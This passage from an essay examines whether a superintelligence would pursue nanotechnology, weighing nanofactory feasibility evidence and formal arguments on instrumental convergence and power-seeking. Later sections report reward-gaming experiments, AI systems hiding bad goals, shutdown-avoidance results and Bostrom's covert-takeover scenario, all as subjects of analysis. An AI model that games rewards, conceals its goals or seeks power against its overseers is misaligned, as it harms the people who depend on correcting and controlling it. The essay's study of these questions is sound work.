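| Time to double | just over two hours for one strain of algae | under three hours |
| Materials | protein, wood, bone and shell, among others | diamond, silicon and aluminum oxide, among others |

Cells copy themselves about as quickly as Drexler's factory would, but their building steps are at least 50,000 times slower and far less accurate. Cells compensate by using many ribosomes at once and destroying faulty proteins. An engineer could use the same methods, so a factory with slow building steps might still copy itself quickly.

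The range of products is the more serious gap. A ribosome can follow any instructions written in its own code, but it makes only chains of amino acids, so a different strand of RNA can't make it produce a laser. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they call ribosomes universal only for the building blocks of life. Biology is good evidence that someone could build other small self-copying machines, but weaker evidence that one such system could make nearly everything modern industry makes.

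Even excellent machines would need raw materials. *grey goo is unlikely*, a technical critique of microscopic self-copying machines, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that needed a rare element would have the same problem outside a factory. The critique also notes that it is hard to keep one part of a very small machine much hotter than another, so such a machine couldn't melt its materials as many 3D printers do. Neither point rules out a desktop nanofactory that is supplied with feedstock and joins molecules without melting them.

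### Putting two carbon atoms on diamond

Diamond is stiff and strong, so it was an obvious choice for molecular machinery. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, recounts researchers' attempts to develop a way of building with it. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small cage-shaped molecules with a structure like diamond's, but advocates of nanotechnology often use the term for almost any very stiff material.

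Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. They planned to show that they could build with diamond by mechanical positioning, then assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

One of their computer studies examined a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a cage-shaped molecule that held the carbon pair with two germanium atoms at one end. The carbon would readily bond to the surface when the tool was lowered, but pulling the tool away was harder. The carbon was then attached to both the tool and the surface, and detaching it from the surface took less energy than detaching it from the tool. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand covered in glue.

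In five simulated attempts, the germanium tool left the carbon behind once. A version with silicon in place of germanium never did. Even a much better tool would not be good enough for manufacturing. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares describes one of Drexler's designs, a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 placements. If each had a 99 percent chance of success and there was no way to repair mistakes, the chance of a perfect gear would be:

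0.99¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

That is about one in 43 million. For an even chance of a perfect gear, each placement would have to work about 99.96 percent of the time.

The project's researchers later reported that a more advanced simulation left the carbon in place every time. titotal doubted this, because the carbon would always end up in the higher-energy state. A reader replied that the simpler calculation may have left out vibrational energy, which could change which outcome is energetically favored. The study also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbor. Keeping the tools apart might solve both problems, but a nanofactory would need huge numbers of them working close together.

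Moriarty led the only experimental team in the project. He had joined after criticizing Drexler's ideas in detail in a 2004 debate. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the individual atoms on the relevant surface, and without such images nobody could tell whether a placement had worked. The team moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but that didn't involve placing any atoms.

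titotal found almost no work on the subject after 2013 and concluded that research on building diamond this way was "fairly dead", while defending it as an honest attempt at a very hard problem. One reader had heard of at least two private companies that were still pursuing it. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all. The guess covers other materials too, although most of the evidence is about diamond.

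Yudkowsky, who had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", responded that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because he thought it made people worry too much about the lack of any known way to build diamond mechanically. He said he meant small machines with stronger bonds than biology uses. This broader description avoids the problem with diamond, but it leaves no specific design for anyone to check.

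### Pushing, folding and designing

Researchers have had more success with other kinds of nanoscale construction. In 1990, a team at IBM used the tip of a scanning probe microscope, which can sense and move individual atoms, to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms. In 2003, another group moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface using only mechanical force. titotal also describes "nanocars", four-wheeled molecules that roll across a surface at up to 300 nanometers an hour, at which speed they would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

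These experiments show that people can control individual atoms and molecules, but a nanofactory would have to control a vast number of them. A single tip placing a million atoms a second, Drexler's cautious figure for one device, would take about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon. The proposal therefore depends on enormous numbers of devices working at once, and nobody has shown how to make them.

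Chemists have also built a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule, carries it to another spot and puts it down. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid make the arm move. Its parts are ordinary organic molecules, not diamond.

In DNA origami, researchers choose DNA sequences so that the strands fold themselves into a particular shape when mixed. Researchers have made spheres, cubes and flasks this way, and one team used a DNA device to target tumors in mice. Proteins are harder to design than DNA structures because their folding is harder to predict, but AI has helped a great deal. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for developing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

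Drexler would start with this softer kind of technology. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he described a printer made of biological molecules that would work in liquid. Tiny light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometer. The head would uncover a reactive spot on the workpiece, and the right building block would drift in from the liquid and attach itself. Engineers could use such printers to make stiffer machines and gradually reduce their reliance on the liquid until they reached a dry nanofactory.

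Soft machinery vibrates much more than the stiff devices Drexler wants in a nanofactory. At room temperature, a device with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per meter, 1/200 of Drexler's figure, would typically move by about 0.2 nanometers, more than the distance between neighboring atoms in diamond. It could still place large blocks accurately but couldn't reliably choose between neighboring atoms. The soft printer would therefore have to build something much stiffer than itself. Jones's doubts are about this transition, and Drexler himself says he hasn't written much about how to replace the liquid with machinery.

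### How far thinking could replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could probably work out how to build advanced nanotechnology, because they see it as mainly a problem of thinking. They expect testing to be fairly short but call this a guess. titotal expects testing to take a much larger share of the time. An AI system can learn the board game Go by playing a hundred thousand games a minute, but a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed.

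Simulation can replace some experiments, but the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems. Researchers therefore use approximations, and high-quality calculations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One of titotal's readers thought this would be only a minor obstacle for a patient AI, which could also put far more effort than people can into finding better approximations. Another pointed out that an AI might need much better computers to design nanotechnology, but need nanotechnology to build those computers.

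A simple model shows why the two sides reach such different conclusions. Suppose a project would take people *T* years, experiments account for a fraction *f* of that time, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster. The new time is:

T × (f + (1 − f)/s)

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. Using that figure and titotal's 60 years gives these results:

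| Share of the time spent on experiments | New time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
| 10% | 6 years |
| 1% | 7 months |

In every case, experiments take up nearly all of the remaining time, so thinking even faster would make almost no difference. To finish sooner, an AI would have to get by with fewer experiments, choose them better or run more at once. Running them in parallel would help least when each depends on the result of the last.

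No amount of extra work on the tool would have helped Moriarty's team see the diamond surface. But a better planner might have asked early on whether anyone could see it, and started with silicon. That would have saved the ten months spent on diamond and perhaps years of calculations about it, though whatever the planner chose instead would still have needed testing.

AlphaFold is the best example of computation replacing slow laboratory work. Finding the structure of one protein by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. No comparable collection of results exists for building things by mechanical positioning. A superintelligence might need much less data than AlphaFold did, but it would probably have to gather some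 first.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about nanotechnology often run together three claims:

- Better technology is useful to agents with very different goals.
- General-purpose manufacturing is useful to agents with very different goals.
- The nanofactory in *Nanosystems* will work.

Smalley's objections and the failure of the diamond experiments bear mainly on the nanofactory. Even if a nanofactory can't work, the agent that computes digits of pi will still benefit from faster algorithms, and an agent that has promised to build ten thousand houses will still benefit from equipment that can make bricks, pipes and more equipment. Human industry shows that general-purpose manufacturing is possible, but it is uncertain how small, fast and independent the equipment could be.

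*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay by a writer who claims little knowledge of physics, proposes two alternatives to the nanofactory. One is an artificial species that builds machines as bees build hives. Its DNA could easily hold the plans for a power station, since a gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes. The other is a robot factory that can copy itself, for which the essay cites an estimated doubling time of five weeks.

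Readers of the essay were less sure about the speed. One estimated that a machine shop would need about five years to make everything in another machine shop, and even then it couldn't make the electronics or some of the hard cutting tools. A thousandfold increase would take about a year at five weeks per doubling, but fifty years at five years per doubling. Either kind of factory would be useful to a patient agent, but the slower one wouldn't help much if the agent were in a hurry.

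If the nanofactory were impossible, the pi agent would lose more than the paperclip agent, because the pi agent has more use for efficient computers. A builder of von Neumann probes would have to find another way for a small factory to grow into a large one. All three would depend for longer on land, power stations and equipment that their rivals could see and might refuse to sell them.

One of titotal's readers argued that losing an example should still make people a little less confident in the general claim. Suppose Alice keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but she presumably chose the boilers because they seemed the best reason to worry. Similarly, if the most carefully studied design for a desktop factory fails, it becomes somewhat less likely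 that any desktop factory will work, though the failure hardly affects whether such a factory would be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology.

Uncertainty about whether a nanofactory is possible can itself give an agent a reason to do research. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that one is possible. Trying to develop it would use half of the agent's original resources and, if it worked, multiply the output from the rest by ten. If the agent commits to the project at once, its expected output is 0.5 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.725 times what it would have been without the project, so it should refuse. But suppose a test that uses 1 percent of its resources would reveal whether the nanofactory can work. If it can, the agent will have 49 percent of its resources left after development and produce 4.9 times as much as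 before. If it can't, the agent will skip development and produce 0.99 times as much. Its expected output is then 0.05 × 4.9 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 1.19, so the test is worthwhile even though it will probably show that the nanofactory can't work. This depends on having a reliable test that uses few resources, which Moriarty's team did not have for diamond.

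## From useful to have to likely to be pursued

In his convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that having certain things, such as better technology, would help agents with many different goals. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably try to get them, but this second claim needs its own argument.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one. He values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. People often say that an AI "will be incentivized" to do something. Gallow points out that this could mean either that success would help the AI or that trying would be rational for it. The second claim is harder to show, but we need it to predict what the AI will do.

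Some supporters of the thesis have replied that a superintelligence would find technology and resources much less costly to acquire. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer for the milk agent, which minds every minute of delay no matter how intelligent it is. But intelligence can reduce some costs for almost any agent. If better planning means building five prototypes instead of five hundred, it saves steel, which benefits any agent that has another use for it.

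Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically if they succeeded. Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

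For a nanofactory, the first claim is that having one would help the agent. The second is that the agent will probably try to develop one. The third is that it will do so even if it has to take the world's power stations from the people who depend on them. The first two claims could easily be true of an agent even if the third is false.

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each therefore has complete power over the toppings, and they become rivals only if they want different things and won't give way. Similarly, a faster algorithm for computing pi takes nothing from anyone, but a nanofactory that doubles every day would soon need energy that other people are using.

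### Desires chosen at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents the desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible "world", a complete way things could turn out. A world includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can care about how it gets a result as well as the result. For example, the agent that computes digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculation to build a better computer.

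He then treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them:

- We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well.
- A world is as likely to be better than expected by a given amount as it is to be worse by that amount.
- Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Under these assumptions, it is as likely to prefer action A to action B as B to A. If its only options are developing a nanofactory or not, and no further choices follow, the chance that it will develop one is 50 percent.

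With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to come out best, but Gallow proves that each of *n* options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one the agent chooses. That minimum is 25 percent for three options and 12.5 percent for four.

He finds three general biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. If the value of each world follows the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is:

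σ × √(Σ P²)

Here *P* is the probability of each world if the agent takes the action. The standard deviation is σ for an action whose result is certain, 0.71σ for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.32σ for ten equally likely worlds. The action whose result is certain is therefore more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, three actions have about a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being chosen.

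The second bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose the agent will choose between two prizes, but it could first change its desires so that it would certainly take prize A. Changing them gets it one particular world, while keeping them gets it the better of two others. When all three values come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that one of those two is the highest, and so that the agent keeps its desires.

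The third is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. It should take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to each of the other four. If it doesn't mind waiting, the chance of this is only one in five.

Technological innovation isn't on the list. Gallow sees no reason to think that it generally leaves less to chance, and since its results are hard to predict, the first bias may count against it. A new tool often gives an agent more to choose from, so the third bias might seem to favor new technology. But Gallow warns against equating this bias with a desire for power, or even for survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The third bias favors playing, because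 playing can lead to many more choices.

He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is still very unlikely to say either.

### A tool and ten objects

One reader objected that Gallow's result about pairs of actions doesn't answer the question about technology. The reader imagined an agent with a million steps to change the world. It could make a million small edits, or it could use the first step to "improve-technology" and then make 999,999 edits, each ten times as large. If we pick one plan of each kind, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. But the best plan overall might still nearly always begin with "improve-technology".

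An invented example shows how both can be true. An agent can make a clay cup or a clay bowl by hand, or it can first build a tool that lets it make any one of eight metal objects, but no clay ones. It will make only one object, and it doesn't mind building the tool. The values of the ten objects are independent and come from the same distribution.

Each of the ten objects is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, and eight of them require the tool. The best plan therefore starts with the tool 80 percent of the time, even though the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two objects.

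Gallow would not dispute the arithmetic. He says that being better than one alternative is different from being the best of all, and the tool is favored here because it allows more choices. In an earlier reply to the same reader, he had said that more plans may begin with better technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance. These biases work in opposite directions, and he did not know which would be stronger. The reader then offered the "improve-technology" example, which avoids both biases because it has no chance events and gives the agent the same number of actions either way.

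The example of the ten objects can show how the two biases compete. Suppose the values follow a bell curve and the tool is unreliable, so each of the eight plans that use it is equally likely to produce any of several objects. The agent can still make the cup or the bowl with certainty.

| Objects that each tool plan might produce | Chance that the best plan starts with the tool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
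| 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 45% |

The tool remains the better bet if it is slightly unpredictable, but not if it is very unpredictable.

What the agent gives up to build the tool also matters. Suppose the tool is reliable again, the objects have random values between 0 and 1, and building the tool uses up something worth 0.1 to the agent. The chance that the best plan starts with the tool falls from 80 to 63 percent. If building the tool uses up something worth 0.2, the chance is 48 percent. The agent would still like to have the tool, just as Gallow would like to have a billion dollars, but it probably won't build it.

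### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the clay comes in ten shades, so the agent can make ten different cups and ten different bowls by hand. The tool still lets it make eight metal objects. If the values of all 28 objects are independent, the best plan starts with the tool only 8 times out of 28, or 29 percent of the time. Splitting the two clay outcomes into twenty reverses the prediction, even though the tool is the same.

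If the agent doesn't care about shades, all ten cups have the same value and so do all ten bowls, and the answer goes back to 80 percent. If it cares a little, the answer is somewhere in between. So we can't count the outcomes properly until we know which differences matter to the agent.

The reader's example has the same problem. In a shorter version, an agent moves a marker along a line, starting at 0, and cares only about where the marker ends up. With four moves of one unit, it can finish at −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If it uses the first turn to improve its technology and then makes three moves of ten units, it can finish at −30, −10, 10 or 30. Improving its technology therefore leaves it with four possible endpoints instead of five. If all nine endpoints have independent values, the best plan starts with better technology only 4 times out of 9.

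But most agents that cared about the marker would probably see little difference between 0 and 2. The advantage of better technology comes from reaching places that differ enough to matter to the agent. If the five places near the start are all about equally good, they count as roughly one outcome, and better technology is the best way to start about 80 percent of the time.

The reader's objection is therefore strongest if similar outcomes tend to have similar values, which Gallow's third assumption rules out. That assumption describes most familiar goals poorly. For example, a person who likes a room at 20 degrees will almost certainly like it at 20.1. But anyone who drops the assumption needs to know which outcomes the agent would consider similar, and this already requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

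### Turner's theorem

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that generalizes the argument about the tool. As Thorstad explains it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. The theorem takes any set of rewards and considers all the ways of rearranging them among the states, rather than assuming that the rewards are independent.

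Suppose one of the ten original objects gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. The reward could be in any of the ten objects, and the agent needs the tool to get it from eight of them. If all ten rewards are different, the highest one is still in a metal object in 80% of the rearrangements.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

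V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting as well as possible from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. E means the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent keeps its object forever and rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the formula gives the average value of the best object available, which is 2/3 for the two clay objects and 8/9 for the eight metal ones.

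The theorem compares two actions, each of which is the only way to reach a separate part of the environment. If the futures available in one part include a relabeled copy of all the futures available in the other, the action leading to the first part is best under at least as many rearrangements as the other action. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. It can keep moving between states in either room, while shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so entering one of the rooms is best under most rearrangements.

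Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for that step. An agent could keep its options open without taking everything it can reach. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and those goals might include saving the whales.

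The theorem would apply to a new technology if the technology led to a larger part of the environment in the required sense. But developing a technology usually closes off some futures, so somebody would have to show that the futures the agent gains include a copy of the ones it gives up.

#### Dreamland

Thorstad's best-known objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the two rooms, and the theorem implies that most rearrangements favor entering Dreamland.

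Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could prevent the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, and would treat Dreamland much like being shut down. But then they can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

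The theorem still holds, because Dreamland satisfies its conditions. The objection is to using the theorem to predict what real agents will do. Like the shades of clay, Dreamland adds many outcomes but little that anyone is likely to care about.

A supporter could reasonably take the second option. The differences between ships, telescopes and medicines, all of which the factory can make, matter to many more goals than the differences between shades of clay, and this is clear without a theorem. But the supporter would then be relying on a judgment about which goals agents are likely to have, and we can't reach that judgment by counting states.

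### Goals that come from training

Developers shape an AI system's goals by training it, not by rearranging numbers at random, and training makes some goals much more likely than others.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements of his values that favor a crime, but would hardly affect the chance that he commits one. He thinks the same is true of an AI system with some ability to learn values and a reasonable, though imperfect, training environment.

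Supporters of the convergence argument reply that developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they often reward something that only approximates it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. One agent, for example, learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A system with bad goals may also have a reason to hide them, so developers may not find out in time.

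Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree. But he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to catastrophic misalignment. He expects language models, which learn from text on nearly every subject, to understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer to a hypothetical question. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act on a long project of its own, which researchers have to test separately.

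The agent that collected keys shows that a wrong goal can still be very close to the one its developers intended. But even a small error can make a large difference to how much an agent values technology. An agent that wants to open every chest is finished once they are all open, while one that wants as many keys as possible could always use better technology for making them. So whether a goal can be fully satisfied can matter more than how close it is to the intended one.

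Training could also directly affect whether an agent pursues better technology. If developers reward an agent for completing long engineering projects, it may learn to begin by improving its tools, because that often works. Or they could reward it for finishing the job with the equipment it has and asking permission before it builds anything new. In either case, a record of what the developers rewarded would be a better basis for prediction than a count of all possible goals.

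### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis with weaker assumptions than Gallow's. He assumes only that swapping values between outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of values is, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

He also distinguishes three strengths of convergence on the more powerful of two options. If one option offers a relabeled copy of what the other offers, perhaps with some extras, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other. If it adds something to what the other offers, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it.

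The eight metal objects the tool offers don't include the cup or the bowl, but any two of them can stand in for the clay ones, leaving six extras. Tarsney's assumptions therefore guarantee only that the agent is at least as likely to build the tool as not. To get the figure of 80 percent, we also need to know how the values are distributed. If nine of the ten objects were equally good and one was useless, the agent could nearly always get a perfect object with or without the tool.

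Many pairs of options can't be compared in any of these ways. Tarsney proves that without more information about the agent's goals, no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent is likely to choose. A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent can have one of two tools. The first lets it eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one-half and leaves each of the others at one-sixth. The table shows the expected utility of each tool to two agents, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

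| | Tool that eliminates an outcome | Tool that makes an outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three good outcomes, one bad | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One good outcome, three bad | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first agent dislikes only one outcome and wants protection from it. The forest agent resembles this one, since it wants to avoid losing a forest it already likes. The second agent likes only one outcome and wants a better chance of getting it, so an agent trying to invent something entirely new is closer to the second. We can't say which tool is more powerful until we know which kind of agent is more common.

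Prediction becomes easier as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could do better than that, whether it is easy to please or not. No agent is likely ever to have absolute power, but coming close would be nearly as attractive. A singleton at technological maturity would be about as close as physics allows, so Tarsney's argument supports Bostrom's claim most strongly in the case Bostrom had in mind. We can infer much less from the argument about an agent with powerful rivals, because seeking power is risky for such an agent and may mean giving up other things it wants.

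An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power or developing new technology. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. They need not cancel out for an AI system whose developers have trained it to avoid seeking power.

### Better than what?

Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but then we need to specify more likely than what. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the usual comparisons give absurd results.

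One definition of promoting a goal compares an action with what would happen if the agent didn't take it. Suppose Artie wants a job at a university. He will get it if he writes to the head of the department or to the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he doesn't write to the head of the department, he will write to the dean. Writing to the head of the department therefore doesn't change his chances, so by this definition it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

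Another approach compares the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is about 91 percent. If he publishes only occasionally, it falls to 75 percent. By this definition, publishing occasionally works against his goal, even though his chance would be only 0.1 percent if he never published.

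Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

An alarming claim about what is useful can become much less alarming once the alternative is stated. Cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison would, but this is no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only options. Sharadin makes the same point about resources. Acquiring an extreme amount is better than acquiring none for almost any goal, but agents will rarely have to choose between the two. Acquiring an extreme amount instead of a moderate amount would be dangerous, but for many goals it is no better. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar to someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store right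 now.

How much the nanofactory helps also depends on the alternative. It would help almost any agent that has to make something and would otherwise have no tools. If the alternative is a good ordinary workshop, the nanofactory would still help the pi agent a great deal, but it might not help someone who needs one chair.

A supporter could answer that the gum is a special case because Sharadin wants it immediately. If he had a year and cared about nothing else, he could use extra money to make sure that the store stayed open and had gum in stock. Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason. Sharadin suspects that such reasons, if they exist, are very weak. But even a very weak reason can be enough when an agent has no reason against acting on it, so the disagreement is then about what the agent would have to give up or risk.

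Sharadin also considers the reply that most of the goals a superintelligence is likely to have would require extreme resources. He says nobody has given a good reason to believe this. Any such reason would have to rely on information about the goals, but Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without it.

### A model with resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that deals with resources directly. In the model, as described in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent decides what to do in each region and how many resources to use there, and a region may return more resources than the agent put in. The agent wants the highest total value across all regions.

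A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a desert, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere, then every best strategy takes resources from the desert. If the agent does care about the desert, but no change there could lower the value it gets by more than five units, every best strategy still takes resources from the desert when a cheap lunch there would let the agent gain more than five units elsewhere.

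As Thorstad describes it, the model can represent some kinds of technology. A region's returns depend partly on its state, so a region with a working factory could return more than bare rock. A machine could also count as a resource that the agent moves from one region to another.

Knowledge is harder to represent in the model. A better algorithm can be useful everywhere at once, but what happens in each of the model's regions depends only on that region's state and on what the agent does and uses there. The agent would have to deliver a copy of the algorithm to each region, as it would a machine. The model also has no chance events, so research never fails unexpectedly.

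The definition of a cheap lunch causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose a factory takes 10 units of resources to build and then returns 3 units at every step. The agent has made a profit after four returns, but at first it gets back less than it put in. The project is therefore not a cheap lunch, and the theorems don't cover it unless a single step is long enough to include the whole project. Most new technology needs this kind of investment, so the theorems are better suited to resources that an agent can simply take.

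Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a universe made of bits. The agent gets one unit of energy by ruining a bit set to 1, and it can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It will ruin bits in a region it doesn't care about to improve one it does care about. But it can never learn to get two units of energy from one bit, or to change two bits with one unit, so it has no technology to develop.

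They conclude that a powerful agent of this kind would probably not leave people with the world they want, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad replies that this conclusion goes well beyond what the theorems prove. The agent's behavior depends on how much weight it gives each region, and the model includes no account of where those weights come from. If its designers gave enough weight to the region where people live, the same agent would move resources into that region instead of taking them out.

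## What the argument is used to predict about advanced AI

If people knew exactly how much weight a superintelligence gave to each part of the world, they could work out where it would send its resources. They probably won't know this, but Bostrom describes three ways to predict its behavior with less information. They rely on its designers' intentions, the motives of a person whose brain served as its template, or convergent instrumental reasons.

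### Designers, templates and convergent reasons

We can sometimes predict what a superintelligence will do from its designers' intentions, even before it exists. Suppose a foundation hires engineers to build a superintelligence that will eradicate malaria. If the engineers can make it pursue that goal reliably, we can expect it to do a great deal about malaria, even if we have no idea how. But to make this prediction, we have to know what the foundation wants and whether its engineers can give a machine that goal.

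If engineers scanned a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, the copy might have the original person's motives. It might keep some of them even after the engineers made it far more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution here, because the scanning or the later improvements could corrupt the copy's goals.

Predicting an AI's behavior from convergent reasons requires the least knowledge of its goal. We only have to know that the goal is one of the many that better technology would serve, and that the system is intelligent enough to notice this. The method therefore becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent. Predictions based on the original motives of a copied brain may become less useful as the brain is improved, since each improvement could change those motives.

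Reasoning about what is useful to an AI also avoids the common mistake of assuming that it wants what people want. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. Expecting a superintelligence to want fame because people do is the same mistake.

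Thorstad's objection about training and Tarsney's point about powerful rivals are both reasons to treat convergence as a starting estimate that more specific information can overturn.

### What the prediction leaves open

Bostrom says that having a convergent reason and recognizing it doesn't make an agent's behavior easy to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares compare instrumental goals to stopping for fuel, which almost every driver has to do eventually, whatever their destination. We can predict that a driver crossing a continent will stop for fuel, but not at which filling station.

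A superintelligence could find a manufacturing method that no human has thought of, perhaps one that uses undiscovered physics. The argument therefore predicts that the system will look for better ways to make things, but not which machine it will build, where or when, or whether it will buy what it needs, ask for it or take it.

The prediction is hard to test because, if a superintelligence never built a nanofactory, a supporter could say that it had found something better. The prediction would become doubtful, though, if very capable systems with large unfinished projects regularly ignored improvements to their tools that required few resources, and nothing in their goals or training explained why.

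### Three forecasts

In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology people could already foresee. He included mature molecular manufacturing, which he expected to lead to very powerful computers, advanced weapons, interstellar probes and the end of aging and disease. He based this prediction mainly on ability, since he thought a superintelligence might be better at research than all humans together. In the convergence thesis, published nine years later, he added a motive for developing better technology, which is that it helps achieve almost any goal.

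Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how an AI might take over the world by improving itself, preparing in secret, and acting openly once nobody can stop it. Technology research is one of six abilities that Bostrom thinks could give it a decisive advantage. Nanotechnology could help it overcome opposition and later build on an enormous scale. In one version, the AI never attacks people directly, but its construction destroys the environment they need to live in.

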